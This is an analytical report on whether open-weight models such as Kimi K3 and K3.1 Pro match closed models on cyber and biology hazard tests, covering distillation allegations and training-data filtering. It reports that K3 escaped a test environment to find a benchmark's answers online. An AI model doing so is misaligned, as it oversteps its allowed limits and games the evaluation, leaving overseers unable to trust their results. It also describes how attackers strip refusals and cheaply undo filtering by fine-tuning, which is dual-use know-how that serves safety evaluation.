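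This is good evidence that hazardous knowledge comes with general knowledge. It is weaker evidence about hazardous tasks, because WMDP has much the same format as several of the general benchmarks and does not require a model to carry out a task. The models were also very unequal. Ren and colleagues list capability scores for eight of them, all open-weight, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, and almost any test would put those two in the same order.

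Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this calculation with the leading models of 2026. The nearest recent studies ask different questions:

- *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined tests of whether AI agents behave safely, not whether they are capable of harm. One measure's correlation with MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 0.85 in the first nine models to 0.16 in twenty. A strong correlation in a handful of models can therefore be an accident.
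- *FUSE* (2026) measured knowledge of biology and chemistry in 12 models but compared it with how they handled harmful requests, and found weak to moderate associations. With only 12 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.57 before it is statistically significant.
- Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compared a Meta coding model with three open-weight models of similar ability: Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick. In tests of biological and chemical risk, Meta's model performed at or below their level.

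Meta's result is what we would expect if parity on general benchmarks carried over to hazardous tasks, but it only compares open-weight models with one another. The carry-over argument is mostly used to compare open-weight models with closed ones, which developers may train quite differently.

### Why similar models can still differ

Differences in release date can inflate the correlation between benchmarks, because a 2025 model outscores a 2019 one on almost any test. Similarly, height predicts reading ability well among people of all ages, because children are shorter than adults and read less well, but it predicts almost nothing among adults alone. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between general benchmarks, and warned that benchmarks covering models from many years tend to show higher correlations.

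A standard formula shows how fast a correlation shrinks when one looks only at similar models:

r′ = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation across all models, r′ is the correlation within the narrower group, and u is the spread of general ability within that group divided by the spread across all models. The formula assumes that hazard scores rise steadily with general ability and scatter equally around the trend at every level. If r is 0.875 and the best models cover a fifth of the full spread, r′ is about 0.34. (Ren and colleagues correlated ranks, for which the formula is only a rough guide.)

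A correlation of 0.875 between general ability and hazard scores leaves about 23% of the variance in hazard scores unexplained. If hazard scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across all models, the difference in hazard scores between two models with identical general scores has a standard deviation of about 10 points. That is small compared with the gap between a 2019 model and a 2025 one, but larger than many of the gaps between leading open-weight and closed models.

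A rank correlation also ignores the size of the gaps between models, so it can be high even when two benchmarks show very different gaps. In July 2026 CAISI published scores for five models on both GPQA-Diamond and CTF-Archive, its set of security puzzles. The rank correlation between the two is 0.9, but the GPQA scores run from 90% to 96%, while the puzzle scores run from 32% to 71%. Someone who judged cyber capability from the GPQA scores alone would rank the models almost correctly but greatly underestimate the gaps between them.

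The link between abilities may be weakening in newer models, but this is uncertain. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one general factor explained 92% of the variance in scores on four benchmarks among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. With only four models, the largest factor must explain at least a third of the variance even if the tests are unrelated, so the drop is weak evidence at most.

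The reason benchmark scores rise together matters more than exactly how closely they do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so raising it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all the ones their customers want. Both worlds would produce similar correlations between benchmarks, but only in the deep world would an open-weight model that matched a closed one on those benchmarks reliably match it on a task the open-weight model hadn't been trained for.

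Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world. After it removed general ability from its data, a second, weaker pattern remained, in which Anthropic's models did well on tasks that require acting through software and poorly on advanced mathematics. Recent accounts of training also fit the contingent world. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of openly documented models, describes training separate experts in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, and then merging them. Developers would have less reason to do this if training on one skill raised all the others equally.

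### The same models on general and hazardous tests

The table gives the percentage scores available for six models. The first two tests are general and the others are hazard tests. CAISI ran the general and cyber tests, except for K3, which it assessed jointly with AISI. Reflection tested the open-weight models in biology and chemistry, and SecureBio tested GPT-5.5. A dash means no comparable result seems to be public.

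| Model | GPQA-Diamond | PortBench | CTF-Archive (cyber) | ExploitBench (cyber) | Human pathogens (biology) | WMDP (chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 91.4 | 41.7 | 39.3 | 21.4 | 60–61 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 90.4 | 43.8 | 32 (partly estimated) | – | – | – |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | – | – | – | 32.2 | 60.0 | 77.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 90.9 | 60.7 | 48.4 | 38.1 | – | – |
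| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 95.5 | 78.0 | 70.5 | 40.7 | 64.7 | – |
| Mythos Preview (closed) | 92.9 | 80.1 | 65.6 | 57.2 | – | – |

The chemistry column has no closed model, so the claim that general benchmark parity carries over to hazardous tasks is untested there. Biology has only one closed score. Only cyber has enough pairs to test the claim, and K3, the most debated open-weight model, has no CAISI score on either general test.

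The most useful comparison is between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8. They are level on GPQA-Diamond, and on each of CAISI's three mathematics contests GLM-5.2 scored above Opus 4.8 or at most 2 points below it. But GLM-5.2 trails by 9 points on the security puzzles and by 17 on ExploitBench. The standard errors are about 3 points for each model, so the puzzle gap is probably real and the ExploitBench gap is far too large to be due to chance.

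GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 19 points on PortBench, an ordinary programming test in which a model rewrites a command-line tool in another language. The two models were equal only on general tests that both had nearly mastered, not in general ability, so the security-puzzle results no longer look like a failure of parity to carry over. Across the five models with both scores, PortBench and security-puzzle results have a correlation of about 0.97. Five models are too few to put much weight on that figure, and CAISI partly estimated one of the puzzle scores. Still, for cyber, a hard programming test that developers have not seen seems a much better guide than GPQA.

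Other pairs of models support the argument more directly. CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points overall and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 mini at 749, and both scored 32% on the security puzzles. But part of V4 Pro's puzzle score is an estimate based on the assumption that models have a single general ability, so some of the agreement comes from the method.

Open-weight models can be stronger or weaker at hazardous tasks than their general scores suggest, though people who doubt the carry-over argument usually assume they are weaker. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but similar in cyber to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Anyone who inferred the model's cyber ability from its overall level would have underestimated it, placing the model about two months further behind than it was.

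### Training for public benchmarks

Developers can raise a benchmark score without raising the underlying skill by the same amount. At one extreme, they train on the test questions. Much more often, they make many small decisions with the test in mind. *K2-Horizon*, for example, says that its developers chose the training data mix based on predicted benchmark scores. This is ordinary engineering, and it improves the model if the benchmarks are good, but the largest gains are in the skills the benchmarks measure.

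Prompt wording can also raise a model's score. CAISI ran its mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 with a special prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. Developers have good reason to find the best prompt for a mathematics contest in their launch announcement, but no such reason to publish one for exploit development. A comparison can therefore pair a model's best general score with a less carefully elicited hazard score.

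Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects something similar happened with K3. In *Import AI 465*, he praises the model's scores but finds some brittleness that "smells to me like 'benchmaxxing'", meaning that tuning for benchmarks may have made its skills transfer less well. He offers no test of this, and his company competes with Moonshot. Moonshot itself wrote at launch that K3's overall performance still trailed the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

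If tuning explained the whole difference, open-weight models would fall behind on every unfamiliar test, hazardous or not, as DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly did in CAISI's evaluation. Better general tests would then fix the problem, because the current scores would be exaggerating general ability.

### Specialised skills and long tasks

Even accurate general benchmarks could also leave out something that a hazardous task needs. Turning a software flaw into a working attack takes detailed knowledge of how a particular program uses memory. Growing a cell culture takes judgement about problems such as contamination. A model can be excellent at mathematics, general science and everyday programming with little practice in either of these tasks.

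Even two general skills can be nearly independent. Krakauer found a correlation of 0.04 between scores on HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, although few models had scores on both. An index that averages such tests can give the same score to a model that programs well but has modest knowledge and to one that programs poorly but has broad knowledge. The first would probably be more useful for a cyberattack, and the second for answering questions about virology. A developer may also deliberately make a model weaker on hazardous tasks than its general scores suggest, by filtering hazardous material out of the training data.

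Task length is another reason results can differ. Most general benchmarks consist of separate questions or short tasks, and small differences in reliability compound over a long task, as they did in AISI's simulated network. The effect also appears in non-hazardous tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) had models play timed games of the strategy game Risk against one another. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 performed close to GPT-4.1, somewhat below Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model 10 to 13 months older, and well below the newer Gemini 3.1. The game also rewards speed, so the result may partly reflect how quickly the models answered.

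K3's failures now seem better explained by missing skill than by poor persistence. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 much more reliable over long attacks than earlier open-weight models. It kept track of credentials and systems through repeated setbacks on a test set where GLM-5.2 had solved none of the challenges. On a harder set, FrontierCyber, K3 made progress but produced no verified solution. Its attempts included relevant research on software flaws but did not demonstrate an effect on security. K3 showed the same weakness on ExploitBench, where it never reached the final stage.

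### Whether distillation explains Kimi K3's cyber results

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that behave similarly. In July 2026, less than a week after K3's launch, the US government accused Moonshot of covertly distilling a competitor's model. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that "Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. According to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, he also alleged that the company had built an internal platform for distilling US models on a large scale, which let it switch between methods of access to avoid detection.

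Moonshot did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, and NDTV also reported no reply. A spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington called the accusation "entirely unfounded". China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

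The US accusation predates K3. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April, the US State Department told its diplomats that models distilled in this way "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" without matching the original's full performance. If so, their benchmark parity might not carry over to hazardous tasks.

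The Decoder used the theory to explain K3's cyber scores. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with offensive cyber work. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks, the training data would contain few examples of exploit development. K3 could then match Claude on general benchmarks and still lack its deeper cyber skills. The Decoder adds that the AISI and CAISI results support this explanation, because the evaluators had switched off the US models' external safeguards and so revealed abilities that outsiders could hardly have copied. But the comparison shows only that the closed models have those abilities, and K3 would have trailed them in the same way if Moonshot had never trained it on Claude's answers.

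Kratsios could be right that Moonshot copied Claude even if The Decoder is wrong that copying caused K3's cyber shortfall. The evidence that copying caused it is thin, and there may be little shortfall to explain. K3 was about three months behind at release on a general index and three to five months behind on The Last Ones. Its ExploitBench score was far below the leaders', but several closed models that nobody accuses of copying Claude also failed to reach the final stage, so copying isn't needed to explain K3's failure there.

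K3's biology results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis that safeguards on Claude left a gap in K3's training. Closed models, especially Claude Opus 4, refuse more often in biology than in cyber, so the gap should appear in biology too. But K3 roughly matched GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's written tests. This does not refute the hypothesis, because K3 could have learned written biology from textbooks and papers, whereas exploit development may depend more on practice. Still, the safeguards' effect on copied data can't fully explain K3's capabilities.

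The timing also weakens the claim that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers in particular. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and the US government had it withdrawn about a month before K3 appeared. NDTV quotes a pseudonymous commentator who claims that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally in April or May and who wants to see the government's evidence. The commentator's claim is weak evidence, but K3's mid-July launch leaves only a few weeks in which Fable's answers could have shaped the model, so they could have affected only the last stages of training. The timing does not count against copying from older Claude models.

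Moonshot's own account of K3 doesn't settle whether the model was distilled from another company's. In the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot credits a new architecture and better training methods and data with about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2. It also highlights reinforcement learning in the later stages of training. Third-party notes on *Kimi K3* describe a stage called "multi-teacher on-policy distillation", which follows the training of nine specialised expert versions of the model. These versions appear to be the teachers, which would make this ordinary distillation within one company.

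At least two other explanations fit K3's cyber scores. Moonshot may have tuned the model to public general benchmarks, or it may have spent little effort on offensive cyber skills, which most paying customers do not ask for. Evaluators could run tests to distinguish between these explanations.

| Test of K3 against closed models | If it copied models that withhold cyber help | If Moonshot tuned it to public tests | If Moonshot gave it little cyber training |
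|---|---|---|---|
| Private tests of ordinary programming | Close | Well behind | Close |
| Biology that safeguards block | Well behind | Behind on private tests | Close |
| Cyber work that safeguards allow, such as repairing flaws | Close | Behind on private tests | Well behind |

Only the biology row has results so far, and they fit the last column best. K3's score on PortBench would help fill the first row. According to Clark, AISI said in July that it intended to run its 70 short cyber tasks on K3 once the weights were public. Those results would be most useful if AISI separated the tasks that Claude's safeguards normally permit from those they block. If K3 scored sharply lower on just the blocked tasks, that would be hard to explain without copying. Weakness across all of cyber would instead suggest that the cause was Moonshot's own choice of training.

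Anthropic could provide more direct evidence. If it can link accounts to Moonshot, its records should show which subjects those accounts asked about and how often safeguards blocked the requests. Researchers could also test whether gaps in distillation data produce this pattern, without any information about K3. They could train one copy of a small model on a stronger model's answers to a mix of ordinary questions and harmless cyber questions, and a second copy on the same number of answers, with the cyber answers replaced by non-cyber ones. If the second copy matched the first on general benchmarks but trailed it on security puzzles, gaps in distillation would be a plausible cause of results like K3's. If both copies did about equally well on the puzzles, general skill would have filled the gap, which would strengthen the argument that general parity carries over to hazardous tasks.

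## Removing hazardous material from training data

A developer can also create such a gap deliberately by filtering hazardous material out of its model's training data. Data filtering is one of the few safeguards that can still work after someone has downloaded the weights.

Developers train large models in stages and can filter the data at each one. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents, and the developer can delete those on hazardous subjects. In mid-training, the model continues with a smaller collection that is richer in science, code and other specialised material, and the developer can leave out whole sources. In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks, and the developer can drop hazardous ones, such as breaking into a test program.

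Refusal training leaves hazardous knowledge in the model, where anyone who reverses the training can use it. If the model never learned the subject, removing its refusals only gets the attacker poor answers, and they still have to teach it the subject. Researchers have also tried unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge, but the effect rarely lasts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that attackers can undo existing tamper-resistance techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each step being one small adjustment of the weights.

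Filtering also has drawbacks. The developer has to decide what to remove before seeing what the finished model can do, and dual-use text is hard to sort, because a paper on how a virus spreads may also help people who design vaccines. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that a developer could train the removed material back in at reasonable cost, but that this would be expensive for an adversary. If so, a company could publish a filtered model and keep a version trained on the removed material for vetted researchers.

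### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot published a rare comparison of the same model with and without filtering when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot describes the model on its Kimi blog as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power spent on post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects.

As this training grew, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related content in the general mid-training data and security tasks among the reinforcement-learning exercises. For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

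It measured the effect on its in-house test, xdev-bench-hard, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has to achieve arbitrary code execution within three attempts. The scores for K3 and DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The score for GLM-5.3 comes from a Chinese news report by IT之家, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

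| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without filtering | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The last column is an inference. Moonshot has not published the test, but all five scores exactly fit a test of 21 tasks, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. They would also fit a test whose number of tasks is a multiple of 21.

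If the test does have 21 tasks, the filtered model solved two fewer than the model trained without filtering. A difference that small could easily be luck, so it is only weak evidence that filtering reduced the model's ability at all. The filtered model still solved ten more tasks than K3, which luck would rarely produce. Further training without filtering added 12.

The score could also understate the effect, because a model that solves nearly every task within three attempts may still often fail on a single attempt. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%. An attacker could make up the difference with one or two more attempts per task.

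There are good reasons to expect the filtering to have a small effect. Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, so K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had already learned. Moonshot also left in the general coding exercises, which may teach much of the same skill as the material it removed.

### Near-parity in coding, a gap in exploits

IT之家 published a table of results, apparently Moonshot's own, for K3.1 Pro and its rivals. A few of these results show how the cyber scores compare with the rest.

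| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 65.7 | 57.9 | 58.2 | 66.4 |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 75.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 94.2 | 93.7 | 96.1 | 93.9 |
| Program Bench (coding) | 31.5 | 53.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| HLE-Diamond (expert knowledge) | 39.4 | 55.1 | 65.8 | 60.9 |
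| ExploitBench (cyber) | 74.7 | 83.0 | 100 | 91.0 |
| ExploitGym (cyber) | 20.7 | 30.4 | 42.4 | 34.5 |

K3.1 Pro is level with the best closed models or close to them on the first three tests, but it trails all three on the two cyber tests. It trails Opus 5.5 by 16 points on ExploitBench and 14 on ExploitGym, but also by 33 on Program Bench and 21 on HLE-Diamond, where Moonshot had no safety reason to filter anything. The cyber gaps may therefore come from the model being weaker on harder tests, not from the filter. Only the comparison with the unfiltered version isolates the filter's effect, and that comparison is based on about two tasks.

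The scores are also not strictly comparable. Maier notes that Moonshot ran its own model at maximum reasoning effort, mostly inside Anthropic's Claude Code program, and took rivals' scores from leaderboards, other companies' documents and its own runs.

### Whether the release met Moonshot's principle

According to The Indian Express, Moonshot set itself a rule to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports that the company also says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

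Maier objects that outsiders cannot check this because it rests on an internal benchmark. He is right about xdev-bench-hard, and the published table omits closed models' scores on it. But ExploitBench is public, and K3.1 Pro scores at least 8 points below each of the closed models listed. If those scores are accurate, K3.1 Pro did not extend the absolute frontier.

The claim about three months has less support. All three closed models in the table came out in September, less than two months before the announcement. The leading US models in an older comparison, the joint UK and US assessment in July, averaged 76% on ExploitBench. K3.1 Pro scored just below that, at 74.7%, but different organisations ran the two tests, so the difference could disappear or grow under identical conditions.

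The July figures also show how much the model improved despite the filtering. K3 scored 32% then. CAISI gave Claude Mythos Preview 57% the same month, and Anthropic had declined to make that model generally available. If the scores are roughly comparable, anyone with enough hardware can now run a filtered open-weight model that does better on this test than Mythos Preview did.

Even if every score were confirmed, Moonshot's rule would still set no limit on how capable a released model can be. It compares a model only with the best closed model, so an open-weight model of any strength complies as long as some closed model is stronger. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) points out that the public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's newer models restrict high-risk cyber uses. An open-weight release that doesn't advance the frontier can therefore still give anonymous people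 help they couldn't get before.

The filter may have mattered more in the narrower comparison with existing open-weight models. On Moonshot's test, it lowered the model's score from one task above DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's to one task below, so the release probably added little to the best exploit-writing ability that people could already download. However, one task is a very small margin to support that conclusion.

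### The case for gradual release

Moonshot also argues that publishing helps defenders. Many organisations depend on old software that rarely gets a security review, and an open-weight model lets them inspect it themselves. The company says cyber capability should spread gradually, so that defenders can use each advance.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview lends this some support. Anthropic gave the model to twelve launch partners, itself included, for defensive work on their own and open-source software. It also offered up to $100 million in free usage and pledged $4 million to open-source security groups. But *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* notes that firms such as Huawei, Lenovo, Yandex and Kaspersky could not get the model at any point. Defenders who were not partners had to use something weaker, whereas anyone can use a downloadable model.

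The word "gradual" is harder to defend. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November. In those 16 weeks, the top score of its open-weight models on Moonshot's own exploit test rose from 33.3% to 81.0%. An organisation that has not reviewed its old software for years is unlikely to find and fix the flaws at that pace, even with a capable model. The filter also weakens defenders, not only attackers, because security teams often confirm that a flaw is serious by showing that somebody could exploit it.

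Developers in China may soon also have a legal reason to filter. The week before the announcement, China's government proposed banning exports of AI-driven technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI-assisted tools for discovering vulnerabilities, according to The Indian Express. The proposal probably did not prompt Moonshot's filtering, since training on this scale takes longer than a week.

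### The weights since November

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on time. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that they became available on 4 November, and IT之家 gives the date as 5 November in China. The licence allows people to modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, with conditions for large commercial users. The weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at full precision, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed. That is far too much for a home computer, but rented servers can handle it.

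No outside cyber test of the released model appears to have been published since. The only independent result that IT之家 reports is for ordinary work, from Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 real user sessions. K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall.

Constantin reports that K3 escaped a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot's exploit test uses flaws that are already public, so a model that got onto the internet might find a solution there. An outside test would be worth having because it could rule this out. The outside team could also fine-tune the model on security tasks to see how quickly the missing ability returns, which none of the published accounts describes Moonshot doing.

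### Filtering biology out of a small model

The best evidence on how well the effects of filtering survive further training comes from biology. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford trained several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in pre-training and 50 billion in mid-training. The models differed in their filtering but not in their design or amount of training, so the team could measure the effect of filtering.

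The filter works in two stages. The team first had another model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. In the first stage, a program searches every training document for those terms and passes any document that contains fewer than two of them. About 92% of the pre-training documents pass this stage, which saves computing power. In the second stage, a small language model that the team trained on labelled examples reads each remaining document and decides whether it is hazardous or merely about biology. This keeps documents such as a medical article that mentions pathogens. The whole filter took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

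O'Brien and colleagues tested a strong and a weak filter. The strong filter skips the second stage and deletes every document with at least two listed terms, which removed 8.4% of pre-training documents and 9.4% of mid-training documents. The weak filter does the same in pre-training but uses both stages in mid-training, where it removed 5.0% of documents. The team preferred to delete too much rather than too little, but saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

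The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the biology questions in WMDP. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on hazardous biology, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards had. Homeland Security Newswire's *Filtered Data Stops Openly Available AI Models from Performing Dangerous Tasks* reports that this training used up to 25,000 papers.

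That is a large improvement on refusal training and unlearning, but 300 million tokens is not much for a determined attacker. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token:

6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 300 million tokens ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations

Retraining would take about nine hours on an H100 processor sustaining 400 trillion calculations a second, and would cost less than $20 at $2 an hour. The attacker would also have to collect the papers and know how to train a model. For a larger model, the cost would rise roughly in proportion to the number of parameters it uses for each token. Still, the adversary OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss might have had a seven-figure budget, and the experiment did not test a budget close to that.

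Newer methods may make filtering harder to undo. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also interrupted normal training with steps that push the model away from predicting such text correctly. To make the resulting one-billion-parameter model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does, an attacker would need more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Undoing filtering takes so little effort that 20 times as much is still a small amount, but the benefit relative to the damage to other abilities improved as the models grew.

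### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering has a second limit, which remains however well a model resists further training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt. A search tool can find such information and add it to the prompt automatically. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can attach such a tool, as OpenAI did in its worst-case tests.

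The team had some success with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal processing. It worked well together with filtering, because circuit breaking made it harder for the model to use information in the prompt and filtering made it harder to retrain the model. But an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt defeated every defence the team tested.

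An attacker who relies on this route must find the right information and recognise it. A novice may be unable to do either, so filtering could still keep help from the people OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 are meant to cover. It would give less protection against a trained biologist with access to a library.

### Filters on models that people use

According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI removed harmful material from the pre-training data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It reused filters built for GPT-4o to catch content on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI published no results for an unfiltered gpt-oss, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference the filtering made. It clearly did not remove all knowledge of the subject, since gpt-oss with its refusals removed did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's questions about human pathogens.

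The same problem affects specialised models of biological sequences. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Other researchers later fine-tuned it on such genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, or therefore how much of the lost ability the fine-tuning restored. Some knowledge may also survive filtering without showing up in response to ordinary questions. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* therefore recommends looking for it in a model's internal representations as well as in its answers.

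### Why facts are easier to remove than coding skill

Filtering works best on facts that a model can learn only by reading them, such as the opening hours of a particular library. A model cannot work these out by reasoning, so it can only guess if the page listing them is left out of its training data. Much hazardous biology is similar because it consists of experimental results. Deleting the papers that report these results removes the knowledge without affecting the model's grammar, arithmetic or programming.

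Software flaws are different because the evidence is in the program itself. In Moonshot's test, the model had the source code, so it needed to read it closely, form a theory about what would go wrong and keep testing that theory. Ordinary programmers do the same when they fix a bug. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* reports that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to exploit flaws, and that the ability emerged from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. Filtering out such an ability would mean making the model worse at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

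Cyber also has material that a model could learn mostly by reading. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection excluded exploit collections, malware source code and descriptions of attackers' methods from Beam's training data, and added refusal training for cyber. Such filtering could make a model use known techniques less readily, but it is less likely to stop a model that programs well from rediscovering them.

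Biology requires more than memorized facts. Working out why a flask of yeast has stopped bubbling takes general knowledge of cells and experiments, and a filter broad enough to remove that knowledge would make the model useless to an ordinary laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues tested small models on multiple-choice questions, and the unfiltered version answered only about half of the WMDP questions correctly. Their result does not show that filtering would lower a large model's scores on troubleshooting tests such as VCT, where open-weight models already beat human experts.

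In the available evidence, filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models (Rathi and Radford, cited in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*). But the largest model they tested had 1.8 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion. A model that large may be better at inferring the missing facts from the science it has read, which would weaken the filter.
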